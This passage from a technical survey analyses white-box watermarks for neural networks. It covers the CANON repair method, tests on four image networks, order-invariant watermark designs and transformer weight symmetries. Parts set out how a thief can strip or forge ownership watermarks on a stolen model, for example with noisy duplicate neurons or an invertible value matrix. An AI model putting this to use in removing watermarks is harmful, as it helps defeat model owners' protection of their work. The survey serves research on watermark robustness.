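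If a producer has two consumers, a clique has to cancel in both. Weights of 5 and −5 in one consumer cancel, but weights of 2 and −1 in the other would add an unwanted g to its input. A thief who wants to preserve the model's function must follow this rule. The rule also helps the owner, because a group whose weights cancel in one consumer but not in another contributes to the model's function, and CANON leaves it in the model.

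Both sides of a residual addition must have the same channel layout. When CANON removes or merges channels on one side, it therefore makes a matching change on the other, then rewrites everything that takes the sum as input. Concatenation is easier because each branch keeps its own channels. If the branches have matrices M1 and M2, the matrix for the joined list has M1 and M2 as blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

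Some layers restrict what CANON can do. Grouped convolutions process their channels in separate blocks, so M may not mix channels from different blocks. A depthwise convolution applies each filter to a single channel, so CANON can only scale channels and, under some conditions, remove them. When a network flattens its feature maps before a fully connected layer, a channel of 4 × 4 positions becomes 16 inputs, and all 16 must change in the same way.

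Yan and colleagues already dealt with residual shortcuts and Inception branches in the original attack paper. Jiang and colleagues understate that work when they describe the original attack as confined to single layers and present this attack as more demanding. They do add a general rule for cases like shortcuts and branches, and they test attacks that apply several methods in a row.

### Tests on four networks

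Jiang and colleagues tested four image networks. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet rely on residual additions, while Inception-v3 and DenseNet rely on concatenation. They put each of the nine watermarks from the 2023 study into each network, then attacked the watermarked network in five ways: with zero neurons, cliques, splits, a random sequence of all three, and a version of the sequence that varies between parts of the network. The attacks added 20% or 50% more channels to every eligible layer. Each step in a sequence widens the already enlarged layer, so three steps of 20% make a layer 1.73 times as wide and nearly triple the number of weights between two such layers.

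Nearly all of these tests used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, which the researchers resized and copied into three colour channels. They repeated the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-100, a harder set of colour photographs in 100 classes, where they added up to 100% more channels to the network. In total, the tests covered 540 combinations of network, scheme, attack, strength and dataset.

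In every combination, accuracy was the same before the attack, after it and after recovery. Most recoveries took on the order of ten seconds on a server with two graphics processors. The random sequences took longest. Recovery time also rises with the number of probes and the size of the buckets, because CANON compares channels pair by pair within each bucket.

On watermarked models that nobody had attacked, CANON removed no weights and changed no layer's shape, for all nine schemes and all four networks. The paper also reports that the watermark readings stayed the same, but some changed slightly, by at most 0.039 (5 of 128 bits) for Lottery Verification on EfficientNet. None of these models contained legitimate duplicate neurons, though, and CANON would shrink a model that its developer had enlarged by copying neurons.

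The attacks were milder than they could have been. Each split turned one channel into a large set of copies, and each clique repeated one random filter, so a layer with 64 channels would contain a single group of 13 or 14 duplicates. The rescaling factors ranged from 0.6 to 1.4, a far narrower range than Yan and colleagues used. The thief never flipped signs or enlarged the filters with a border. The use of digit images is a limited concern because the algebra does not depend on the images, but models trained on harder tasks could contain more near-duplicate neurons.

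### What "100% recovery" means

Jiang and colleagues report that CANON restored the watermark in every run. The result depends on a comparison with the owner's reference model, which the paper calls a certificate. The program takes the incoming weights w_i of each channel in the recovered layer and the weights v_j of each channel in the reference, and computes

R(i, j) = ‖w_i − v_j‖ / ‖v_j‖.

It then pairs the channels greedily, starting with the smallest difference. The model passes if no pair differs by more than a set tolerance. In effect, this realigns the model's channels with a stored copy.

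All 540 combinations passed. In the runs where the paper reports the size of the difference, it was 0.0000, so the removal step had eliminated the dummy neurons and left the model's own weights intact. This is a strong result for the removal step, but it makes the paper's comparison of seven tolerances, from 0.001 to 0.1, largely uninformative, since a difference of 0.0000 passes all of them.

The watermark scores that accompany the certificate add no further evidence, because once the weights match the reference, the extractor must return the same result as it does on the reference. In every case, the score after recovery equals the marked model's score before the attack, even where that score was imperfect. For example, RIGA on EfficientNet matched 0.9062 of its bits both before the attack and after recovery.

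The published description of the certificate must be incomplete. The formula does not account for scaling, so a filter the thief multiplied by 1.4 would differ from the original by 0.4 and fail even at the loosest tolerance. It also accounts for reordering only in a layer's outputs, while the scheme of Uchida and colleagues is sensitive to the order of the layer's inputs. The program presumably realigns more than the paper describes.

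Jiang and colleagues also ran the extractors on the recovered weights without aligning them to the reference, and they report these fallback scores in brackets in their tables. The next table gives the scores, as the share of message bits read correctly, for ResNet-18 on digits with 20% more channels. "Shuffled" means that the thief also reordered and rescaled channels.

| Scheme | Aligned to reference | Zero neurons, shuffled | Zero neurons, not shuffled | Split, shuffled | Split, not shuffled |
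|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.578 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.578 |
| RIGA | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.969 |
| IPR-GAN | 1.000 | 0.516 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Greedy Residuals | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Lottery Verification | 1.000 | 0.477 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| DeepSigns | 1.000 | 0.484 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| IPR-IC | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.555 |
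| DeepIPR | 1.000 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.359 | 0.578 |
| Passport-Aware Normalization | 1.000 | 0.516 | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.587 |

With shuffling, every scheme except RIGA scores at about chance even after the dummy neurons are removed, possibly because RIGA's extractor is a trained network. The same holds for the other three networks at this strength, where scores excluding RIGA range from 0.33 to 0.59. For the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the zero-neuron attack had lowered the score from 1 to 0.570, and cleaning raised it to 0.578, recovering less than 2% of the loss.

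The paper claims that these fallback scores are typically higher than the scores on the attacked model. In the 40 comparisons on ResNet-18, excluding RIGA, the fallback score was higher in 18, lower in 21 and the same in one, as we would expect from two sets of random readings.

When the attack does not shuffle or rescale neurons, removing the added zero neurons or cliques returns five of the nine schemes to a perfect score with no reference, and IPR-IC reaches 0.930. The message was still in the weights, but in positions the extractor did not read. Splits are harder to reverse even without a shuffle, probably because the merged neuron may not return to its original position, which shifts its neighbours along. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping and merging can relabel channels in this way.

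(One oddity weakens the comparison slightly. The 45 scores on the attacked models, before any cleaning, are identical to four decimals whether the thief shuffled or not. A real reading should change when the order of the channels does. These numbers may be the output of a fallback for layers of the wrong size.)

CANON can thus remove these dummy neurons without a reference model, but it generally cannot restore the order of those that remain. Every order of a layer's neurons gives the same function, so the model's behaviour on the probes does not reveal the order the owner used. A thief can shuffle the neurons without affecting the model's performance, and nearly always will. Despite its name, CANON does not produce a canonical form in the strict sense, because two equivalent models with different neuron orders would come out in different orders.

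Yan and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023. Their second defender also removed all the dummy neurons but failed to read the message. The two groups differ mainly in that Yan and colleagues think a defender usually lacks the original model, whereas Jiang and colleagues assume that a white-box verifier typically has it. An owner will normally have kept a copy, and can show it to a court without revealing anything new to the thief, who already has the same model.

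In *MeMark*, an attacker who had a copy of the model from just before the watermark was added looked for the weights that had changed most and set 0.1% of all weights back to their old values. This raised the error rate of the main watermark from 11.9% to 25.0% with almost no effect on the model's performance, so owners should keep that copy secret.

### Matching with the duplicates still in place

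An owner with a reference model can sometimes skip the removal. *MeMark* reports a test that duplicated each of a layer's 128 channels, divided the outgoing weights between the two copies and shuffled the resulting 256. Reading the watermark directly gave an error rate of 0.562. The test then ran ordinary, non-secret inputs through the suspect model and the protected release, and matched the 128 original channels to those among the 256 that responded most similarly, which reduced the error rate to zero. On an unrelated model, the error rate after the same procedure was 0.531, so matching did not create a false positive there.

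This works because *MeMark* reads the neurons' internal state, and both copies have the right state. A clique would be left over after the matching, as long as none of its members resembled a real neuron. Schemes that read weights need an extra step if a thief has split neurons in the layer before the marked one. The split divides the marked layer's input weights among the copies, as with the 3 and −1 that replaced a 2 in the toy network, and the owner has to add them up again before the extractor can use them.

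Matching by response also tolerates some fine-tuning and pruning. The error rate after matching was at most 0.031 when a plain shuffle of the 128 channels was combined with fine-tuning for 100 or 800 steps, or with pruning of 50% or 90% of the weights. *MeMark* does not report these combinations for the duplicated channels.

### What the message adds to matching weights

If the certificate passes and the suspect's weights equal the owner's to four decimal places, the owner has shown copying without reading any of the watermark's bits, because two separate training runs would not produce that match by chance. The watermark is then useful only for questions the match does not settle.

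An owner who gives each licensee a copy with a different message can find out who leaked the model by aligning the suspect to one reference and reading the licensee's name from the message. Comparing weights could also identify the licensee, but the owner would have to keep every copy and find the closest. Keys are much smaller than copies. One for *MeMark* takes about 1.6 KB, compared with 861.7 MB for the model it protects.

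A message can also help when the match is only approximate. Two companies that fine-tune the same public model will end up with similar weights even if neither stole from the other. The public model does not contain one company's private message, so finding that message in the other company's model is evidence of copying, provided the message's owner has checked that alignment does not create it by itself.

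Neither a match nor a message shows who had the model first. A thief can present the stolen model as his own reference, and in the *MeMark* tests a claimant who could inspect a finished model was able to pick a key that already fitted it. The remedy is to register a timestamped hash before release, as in Poursiami and colleagues' scheme. In *MeMark* the hash covers the release name and the exact model file as well as the key and the owner's identity. The registration alone establishes the date, and an owner could register the hash of a model that has no watermark. The watermark is needed to connect the registered identity to an altered copy, whose file hash no longer matches.

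### Attacks that leave no exact duplicates

CANON looks for neurons that are proportional to one another, so a thief who knows this can avoid making any, most simply by adding a little noise to the copies. Take a clique whose members have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1.1, 1). At the input (1, −1.05), the first sum is −0.05 and the second is 0.05, so the first neuron is off and the second is on. Because their patterns differ at this input, CANON puts them in different buckets and never compares their ratio. Using more probes makes it easier to tell unrelated neurons apart, but it also makes noisy copies more likely to differ.

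This slightly changes the model's outputs. At (1, 1) the two neurons have activations of 2 and 2.1, so with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 they no longer cancel, and the output drops from 8 to 7.5. With outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5 it drops only to 7.95. The thief can therefore choose how much accuracy to give up, but nobody has yet measured how much noise would defeat CANON or how much accuracy would be lost. A thief with training data could get a similar effect by fine-tuning after the attack, because copies with unequal outgoing weights would become less alike. The published tests include neither the noise nor the fine-tuning. An obvious improvement to CANON would be to tolerate a few differing bits instead of requiring patterns to match exactly, though this could group more neurons that are merely similar.

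Other constructions preserve the function exactly and still seem likely to get past the search. For example, the thief can add a neuron with a constant output and subtract its contribution from the next layer's biases. This neuron isn't proportional to any normal neuron and its outgoing weight isn't zero, so CANON's rules don't remove it, and the layer keeps one extra channel. The owner could check for constant outputs and move their contributions back into the biases. *DeepEclipse* poses a similar difficulty because the mixed sums it creates are generally not proportional to one another. Undoing even its base version requires a separate repair.

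A sign flip inside a batch-normalized layer does not show up in the activations that CANON records, so the search for duplicates would work as usual. At the next stage, the certificate would compare w with −w, find a difference of 2, and reject a perfect copy. Matching by absolute cosine similarity, as in the realignment methods, avoids this error.

The largest gap is in the kinds of network covered. CANON can follow a change in the channels through convolutions, fully connected layers, additions and concatenations, but it stops at any step that mixes channels in another way. Jiang and colleagues treat layer normalization and attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words, as barriers that no reordering, rescaling or removal may cross. Every transformer block contains both. In principle, CANON could still clean the hidden layer between two consecutive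 fully connected layers of a block, because there is no barrier between them, but it was tested only on four convolutional networks.

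## Watermarks that can be read in any neuron order

An owner can skip the repair step by using an extractor that returns the same watermark for every equivalent version of the model. In 2022 Yan and colleagues urged designers to build watermarks on features that stay the same when neurons are reordered, rescaled or sign-flipped. Such features are easy to find, but they hold less information than the weights, and most of them change when a thief adds dummy neurons.

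Sign flips are the easiest edit to neutralize. Batch normalization multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by the fixed factor γ/σ, so the owner can fold that factor into the weights. A sign flip negates both γ and the weights, which leaves the folded weights unchanged. Below, w stands for a neuron's folded incoming weights and v for its outgoing weights. (Group and layer normalization compute σ afresh for every input, so the owner cannot fold it in.)

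### Sums and sorted lists

The simplest order-free quantity is a sum over the neurons in a layer,

w1 + w2 + … + wn.

For the toy network, the sum is (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1), whichever neuron comes first. The averaged filter of Uchida and colleagues is such a sum divided by the number of filters. Averaging over the input channels as well would remove its dependence on the order of the previous layer, but would reduce the layer's 36,864 weights to nine numbers, one for each position in the 3 × 3 grid.

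Nine numbers are too few for a 256-bit message. A linear extractor can turn them into fewer than 2^50 different strings of 256 signs, so it can produce almost none of the 2^256 possible messages. As a general rule for linear extractors, Wang and Kerschbaum say the message should have fewer bits than there are numbers to hold it.

The owner can also compute one number per neuron and read the sorted list, which doesn't record which neuron each number came from. If each of 64 neurons stores one bit, an extractor can distinguish 2^64 messages when the order is known, but only 65 (about 6 bits) from the sorted list, because it can only count the ones. If each neuron stores one of 16 levels, the figures are 2^256 and about 2^52.

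*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* takes the opposite approach and stores the message in the neuron order itself. Its example is a language model with 32 layers and two permutations per layer, each carrying 4 bits, for a total of 256 bits. An extractor that ignores neuron order cannot read a message stored this way, and a thief can erase it with one shuffle.

Another option is to give each neuron an address. In a 64-neuron layer, six bits in a neuron's own weights could identify it, and four more could hold its share of a 256-bit message. The extractor would need to know the order of the inputs to read those bits, so this works directly only in the first layer.

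### Removing the scale

Plain sums do not survive rescaling. If the thief multiplies the first toy neuron's incoming weights by 4, the sum changes from (4, 1) to (7, 7). One remedy is to divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length before using them. Another is to multiply the length of the incoming weights by the length of the outgoing weights,

‖w‖ ‖v‖.

This product is √5 × 2, or about 4.47, for the first toy neuron and √10 × 1, or about 3.16, for the second. After the thief's rescaling, the first neuron's product is 4√5 × 0.5, which is still about 4.47.

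The owner can get more numbers from the normalized weights by multiplying them in pairs. If a neuron's normalized weights are a and b, the owner computes a², ab and b² and adds up each product over the layer's neurons. In the toy network, the sums are 1.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Negating a neuron's weights does not change these products, so they also survive sign flips in tanh networks, where there may be no normalization to fold in. A neuron with 576 incoming weights gives 166,176 such products, but the owner cannot set all the sums independently in a layer with 36,864 weights.

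Dummy neurons change all of these quantities. A clique of two neurons, each with incoming weights (1, 1) and with outgoing weights 5 and −5, changes the plain sum from (4, 1) to (6, 3) and adds two entries of 7.07 to the top of the sorted list of length products. Zero neurons are less of a problem for that list, because their length products are zero and the owner can ignore them.

### A standard order

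Alternatively, the owner can compute a neuron order from the model itself. The owner first fixes the scale as the second defender in the 2023 study did, working from the input and moving the length of each neuron's incoming weights into its outgoing weights. The owner then sorts the neurons in each layer by the length of their outgoing weights and runs an ordinary extractor on the sorted model.

In the toy network the outgoing lengths become 4.47 and 3.16, so the first neuron stays first. The extractor reads (0.45, 0.89, 0.95, −0.32), computes −0.50 and 1.21, and returns the original message, 01. It returns the same message after any combination of reordering and rescaling.

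This method's weakness is that slight changes to the weights can change the order. If fine-tuning pushed the second neuron's score above the first's, the two would trade places and the extractor would return 10, with both bits wrong. This happens because the method uses the scores to arrange other numbers, whereas a sorted list of the values themselves would hardly change when two nearly equal values crossed.

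Close scores are common in wide layers, which is why the NeuronMap paper found ranking by weight size too fragile. An owner could train the scores to be further apart, but this quickly becomes impractical as layers get wider. Keeping neighbouring scores 5% apart requires the largest score to be about 22 times the smallest in a layer of 64 neurons, and about 67 billion times the smallest in a layer of 512.

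A dummy neuron disrupts the ranking more than a close score does, because a dummy near the top moves every neuron below it down a place. In the toy network, the two clique members would take the first two places, but the owner could remove them with CANON before sorting. Removing the dummies and then sorting would make the watermark readable without a reference model, as long as later training had not changed the ranking.

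### Multiplying consecutive layers

One simple quantity also survives dummy neurons. For each neuron, the owner multiplies the outgoing weights by the incoming weights, then adds up the results:

v1 w1 + v2 w2 + … + vn wn.

This is the matrix product W2 W1. In the toy network it is 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, −1) = (5, 3). Reordering the neurons only rearranges the terms, and the factors introduced by rescaling cancel within each term. A clique contributes 5 × (1, 1) − 5 × (1, 1) = 0. A split replaces 2 × (1, 2) with 3 × (1, 2) − 1 × (1, 2), which is equal to the original term.

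The product is so robust because it describes the function, at least in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. For every number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and so

f(x) − f(−x) = W2 W1 x.

The toy network outputs 8 at (1, 1) and 0 at (−1, −1). The difference is 8, which equals 5 + 3. Anyone who can query the model can compute the whole product this way, and no function-preserving change can alter it.

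The same reasoning limits every watermark of this kind. If a message survives all function-preserving changes, any two models with the same function must carry the same message. The owner therefore cannot embed it without changing some of the model's outputs. The change may be too small to affect accuracy, but the owner loses one advantage of a white-box mark, which is that it need not affect the outputs at all. In practice, an owner has to choose which function-preserving changes the mark should survive.

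In a deep network, the product of two neighbouring matrices still depends on the order and scale of the layers on either side.

| Quantity | Value in the toy network | Reordering | Rescaling | Dummy neurons | What it still depends on in a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of incoming weights | (4, 1) | no effect | changes it | change it | order and scale of the previous layer |
| Sums of paired normalized weights | (1.1, 0.1, 0.9) | no effect | no effect | change it | order and scale of the previous layer |
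| Sorted length products | (4.47, 3.16) | no effect | no effect | cliques and splits change it | scale of both neighbouring layers |
| Product of the two weight matrices | (5, 3) | no effect | no effect | no effect | order and scale of both neighbouring layers |

In a plain stack of fully connected layers, the owner could remove the last dependence on neuron order by multiplying all the matrices from input to output and ignoring the ReLUs between them. The base version of DeepEclipse would not change this product, because it replaces one matrix with two that multiply back to the original. For a classifier with 28 × 28 images and ten classes, the product has 7,840 entries. This reasoning rests on arithmetic alone, and the scheme is untested. Residual shortcuts would turn the single product into a sum of many, and fine-tuning any layer would affect all the entries. Some language-model fingerprints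 instead use products of matrices within a single layer.

### RIGA's trained extractor

In a convolutional layer, RIGA is exposed to the order of the input channels because Wang and Kerschbaum read the same average over the filters as Uchida and colleagues, whose scheme is exposed in the same way. RIGA then replaces Uchida and colleagues' secret matrix with a small neural network of three fully connected layers. Wang and Kerschbaum train this extractor alongside the marked model to return the message for the marked weights and random messages for the weights of unmarked models, of which they trained 500 for each task.

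Results conflict on how much reordering neurons damages RIGA's watermark. In Yan and colleagues' 2022 tests, reordering alone made about a third of RIGA's bits wrong. In the CANON experiments, RIGA nearly always read at least 89% of its bits correctly from cleaned but still shuffled weights, while Uchida and colleagues' scheme stayed near 50%. Averaging over the filters cannot explain this gap, since both schemes do it. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* offers no explanation.

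One possibility is that the trained extractor returns the message for a wide range of inputs. Its training includes only one marked model, and nothing in that training makes it treat a shuffled copy differently. Wang and Kerschbaum recognized that an extractor could learn to give the same output for every input, and they added the random messages to prevent this.

Their pruning results fit this explanation. In the digit and face models, the error rate was still negligible after they set more than 95% of the weights to zero, starting with the largest. They conclude that no particular subset of the weights holds much of the message, but the result would be the same if the extractor returned the message for anything that did not resemble an unmarked model. However, when they embedded the same logo in two models with separate extractors, the first extractor recovered only an extremely blurred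 image from the second model, which is evidence against that possibility.

A direct test would give the extractor shuffled versions of the marked average, random numbers with the same spread, and weights from new unmarked models. If it returned the message only for the shuffled averages, that would show it tolerates reordering. If it also returned the message for random numbers, a match would be poor evidence of ownership.

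RIGA also shows that hiding a watermark can conflict with making it readable in any neuron order. Its training disguises the marked weights by making their sorted values look ordinary, but an extractor that reads sorted values would need those same values to carry the message.

### The frequency-component watermark

*Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, by Ling Tang and colleagues (May 2025), claims robustness to both reordering and rescaling. It mainly aims to find numbers in a convolutional filter that further training barely changes.

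A filter with three weights in a row, a, b and c, shows the idea. Let ω be the complex number that stands for a third of a full turn, so that 1 + ω + ω² = 0. One frequency component of the filter is

a + b ω + c ω².

If the input is constant, the weights a, b and c all multiply the same number, so a training step changes all three by the same amount. This leaves the component unchanged, because 1, ω and ω² sum to zero.

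The full scheme does this in two dimensions. For an M × N input and a K × K filter, it uses the frequencies (u, v) where u is close to a nonzero multiple of M/K or v is close to a nonzero multiple of N/K. With a 9 × 9 input and a 3 × 3 filter, u or v must be 3 or 6, which selects 32 of the 81 frequencies. At each selected frequency, a filter has a list of complex numbers, one for each input channel.

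Real inputs are not constant, so Tang and colleagues add a separate module alongside the main network. The module keeps only the lowest frequencies of its input, then applies the marked filters. With this module, the chosen components are nearly stable during training.

#### How detection handles order

Tang and colleagues prove that the components are equivariant, meaning they change in step with the filters. If a thief multiplies a filter by 10, its components also grow by a factor of 10. If the thief reorders the filters, the components move with them. The raw weights behave the same way, so the frequency transform gives no extra protection against either change.

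The protection comes from the detection step, in which the owner pairs each filter in the original module with one in the suspect module and computes the cosine similarity of their components at each chosen frequency. The detection rate is the share of these similarities that reach 0.995. Tang and colleagues state that a suitable pairing always exists but do not say how to find it. The method therefore relies on stored filters and a form of realignment. It also extracts no message bits, so it works more like a fingerprint of a deliberately added module.

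#### What the tests covered

Tang and colleagues tested reordering and rescaling on a 256-filter module in AlexNet, an older image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. They shuffled the module's filters with two random permutations and, separately, multiplied all the module's weights by 10 or 100. Detection was 100% in every test. Correct pairing would guarantee this result, because multiplying weights by a positive number doesn't change their cosine similarity.

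The fine-tuning results are more informative. Tang and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-101. Detection was again 100% in all four cases, despite the strict threshold. After fine-tuning, the marked networks were also 0.75 to 3.18 percentage points more accurate than the unmarked ones.

The main experiments do not include dummy neurons, sign flips, or changes to the layer before the module. The last omission matters most because each component has one entry per input channel. Shuffling the previous layer would reorder those entries, and pairing up the filters would not restore their order. A dummy neuron in the previous layer would add an entry, so the lengths would no longer match. Extra filters in the module itself should do less harm, since every stored filter would still have a counterpart.

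The property that protects the components from fine-tuning also makes them easier to overwrite. On a constant input, the output of the three-weight filter depends only on a + b + c, so a thief can add 1 to a and subtract 1 from b, which changes the component but not the output. The real module also lets through some slowly varying signals, so such an edit would have some effect on its output.

To deter overwriting, Tang and colleagues train the network to give wrong answers when someone adds noise to the module's weights. Without this training, the noise did not change accuracy in any of the eight combinations of network and dataset. With it, the noise reduced AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.28% to 43.55%, and ResNet-18's from 92.17% to 72.26%. The training also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks the model, by up to 4.3 points compared with an unmarked network. The test used noise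 at random frequencies, but a thief could instead look for edits that change the output as little as possible.

### Other recent schemes

Several other recent schemes that withstand reordering also restore the neuron order before reading the mark. They include *MeMark*, *HDMark* and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, even though the last builds its mark from invariants. In all three, an owner checking a suspect model needs the original model or a record of its responses, which a truly order-free extractor would not require.

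## The same changes in transformers, and watermarks built from them

Nearly all the attacks and repairs described so far come from experiments on convolutional image networks. Large language models are transformers, which often multiply two weight matrices with no activation function in between. This gives a thief more freedom than in a convolutional network to change those weights without changing what the model computes. The owner can use the same freedom to mark a model without training it, by giving each recipient a different set of weights for the same function.

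### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's hidden vector, a list of numbers, in an embedding table. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds the output of an attention block to the vector, then the output of a feed-forward block. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

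The feed-forward block handles each token separately and works much like the hidden layer of the toy network. The attention block brings in information from other tokens through several heads, each with four weight matrices. For a token with hidden vector z (a row, so weights multiply from the right), a head computes a query z W_Q, a key z W_K and a value z W_V. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is the score between them. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, and W_O maps the result back to the length of the hidden vector.

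Before each block, a normalization step brings the hidden vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean. RMSNorm, which LLaMA and most newer models use, divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean.

### Feed-forward neurons

The simplest feed-forward block computes σ(h W1) W2, where h is the normalized hidden vector and σ is the activation function. As in a ReLU network, a thief can apply the same reordering to the columns of W1 and the rows of W2 without changing the block's output.

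Whether rescaling preserves a transformer's output depends on the activation function σ, as it does in convolutional networks. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that reordering and positive rescaling are the only linear changes that can pass through a ReLU, whereas any invertible matrix can pass through if there is no activation function.

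Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), GELU allows at most a permutation combined with a separate scaling factor for each neuron. In practice, the plain rescaling that did so much damage to watermarks in convolutional networks does not work on a GELU block, because doubling a neuron's input does not double its output. GELU(2) is about 1.95, while 2 × GELU(1) is about 1.68.

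It works again in the gated blocks of LLaMA and similar models, where two matrices read the hidden vector:

(SiLU(h W_gate) ⊙ h W_up) W_down.

SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list h W_up never goes through an activation function, so the thief can multiply any column of W_up by a nonzero number and divide the matching row of W_down by it. The number can be negative, so a gated block also allows sign flips, without needing batch normalization to absorb them. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this rescaling to make a model easier to store in fewer bits. The gate columns must keep their scale, but the thief has to move them too when reordering the neurons.

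The thief cannot mix feed-forward neurons with one another by changing the weights alone. An inverse inside W_down would cancel a rotation applied just before it, but *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that the other weights cannot absorb the rotation itself, so the model would have to carry out an extra multiplication every time it ran.

### Attention heads

Nothing non-linear separates a head's query and key matrices. If P is any invertible matrix, the thief can replace W_Q by W_Q P and W_K by W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹. The score between tokens z and z′ stays the same:

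(z W_Q P)(z′ W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = z W_Q P P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ z′ᵀ = z W_Q W_Kᵀ z′ᵀ.

The thief can change the values in the same way, using a second invertible matrix T to replace W_V with W_V T and W_O with T⁻¹ W_O. Softmax acts on the scores, so T passes through the averaging and cancels with T⁻¹. He can also reorder the heads, since the block adds up their outputs. If the head has biases, he applies the same matrices to them, as *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows. Morrow also proves that a key bias has no effect in this basic kind of attention, so the thief can set it to any value.

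For almost all weights, these are the only changes that preserve an attention block's function. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier proof of this and extends it to the position encoding that most current models use.

A thief can choose T to forge a watermark. Suppose a head has 128 value coordinates. The thief takes 128 rows of W_V that form an invertible square block B, picks any invertible matrix M of the same size, and sets T = B⁻¹M, which turns the block into exactly M. This writes 16,384 numbers of his choosing into the model without training it or changing its function. An extractor that reads W_V by position would then return his message instead of the owner's.

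#### Rotary position encoding

Attention as described so far ignores word order. Rotary position encoding supplies it by splitting each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotating every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed, or frequency. The score becomes

z W_Q R W_Kᵀ z′ᵀ,

where R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Now P and P⁻¹ have R between them, and they cancel only if P R = R P at every distance.

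Scaling the two coordinates of a pair by different factors can change the attention score. For example, let the query be (1, 0) and the key (0, 1), and suppose the thief doubles the query's first coordinate and halves the key's. If the distance between the tokens produces no rotation, the score is 0 before and after the change. If it produces a quarter turn, the key becomes (−1, 0), and the score changes from −1 to −2 because the altered query is (2, 0). If the thief instead doubles both of the query's coordinates and halves both of the key's, the score after a quarter turn is still −1.

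The thief can therefore only rotate and scale each pair, by an angle and a factor of his choice. *QuantMLA* (2026) gives the new weights as W_K R′ S for the keys and W_Q R′ S⁻¹ for the queries, where R′ contains the thief's rotations and S contains his scaling factors. He cannot mix two pairs within a head, because they turn at different frequencies. *GaugeRoPE* (2026) combines pairs of the same frequency from different heads, but only by computing attention from compressed states instead of the usual keys.

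In a head with 128 coordinates, the encoding cuts the thief's choices from 128² = 16,384 numbers to 128. It leaves the matrix between values and outputs alone. (The theorem of van Breugel and colleagues also admits mirror images of a pair, which is a mistake. A mirror image reverses the direction of rotation, so the score changes.)

Models with latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form, rotate only part of each key, and *QuantMLA* applies the restriction to that part alone. Other models normalize queries and keys before rotating them. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that the gains of this extra norm do not commute with the thief's rotations. Scaling different pairs by unequal factors would also change the size that the norm divides by, so the thief would have to put those factors into the norm's gains instead.

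#### Grouped heads

To save memory, many models let several query heads share one key head and one value head. The thief then has to use the same P and T for the whole group. He can swap whole groups, or query heads within a group, but cannot move a query head into another group. With 64 query heads in eight groups of eight, this leaves about 10^41 of the 10^89 possible orders.

Llama-2-70B has these dimensions, with 128 coordinates per head. By Morrow's formulas, the thief could choose 1,048,576 numbers between the queries and keys of one layer if the heads were independent and there were no rotary encoding. Grouping reduces this to 131,072, and rotary encoding to 1,024.

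### The hidden vector and its gains

The thief can also reorder the hidden vector itself by reordering the columns of the embedding table, the rows of every matrix that reads the vector, the columns of every matrix that writes to it, and the gains. Every block adds its result to the same vector, so the whole model must use the same order. The same constraint applies to convolutional networks with residual shortcuts.

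The thief can move gains into neighbouring weights. If g is the list of gains and W is a matrix that multiplies the normalized vector, the model uses only the product diag(g) W. The thief can therefore multiply each gain by a nonzero number and divide the matching row of W by the same number, as long as he does this for every matrix that takes the same output. He can also move the gains entirely into the matrices and set every gain to one.

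Once the gains in an RMSNorm model are all one, the thief can rotate the entire hidden space, which is a stronger change than reordering it. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so applying it before or after the norm gives the same result. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and so does its rotated version (5, 0). To apply a rotation Q, the thief replaces the embedding table E with E Q, each reading matrix W with Qᵀ W, and each writing matrix W with W Q. Tran and colleagues note that this holds strictly only for RMSNorm. A model with layer normalization needs rewriting first.

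| Change | What the thief can choose | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder feed-forward neurons | any order in each block | gate, up and down matrices must agree |
| Rescale feed-forward neurons | one factor per neuron | works in gated blocks, and with ReLU if positive; fails with plain GELU |
| Matrix between queries and keys | any invertible matrix per head | rotary encoding leaves one rotation and one factor per pair; grouped heads share them |
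| Matrix between values and outputs | any invertible matrix per head | grouped heads share it |
| Reorder heads | any order | query heads stay with their group |
| Shift gains | one factor per entry | all matrices that read the norm must compensate |
| Reorder or rotate the hidden vector | any order; any rotation with RMSNorm | one choice for the whole model |

### What carries over from convolutional networks

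Dummy neurons should work in a feed-forward block much as they do in a convolutional layer, because cliques and splits don't depend on the activation function. In a gated block, the copies need the same gate and up weights. The thief then divides the original neuron's row of W_down among the copies for a split, or gives them rows that cancel for a clique. The batch-normalization sign flip has no direct equivalent, though a gated block allows a different one.

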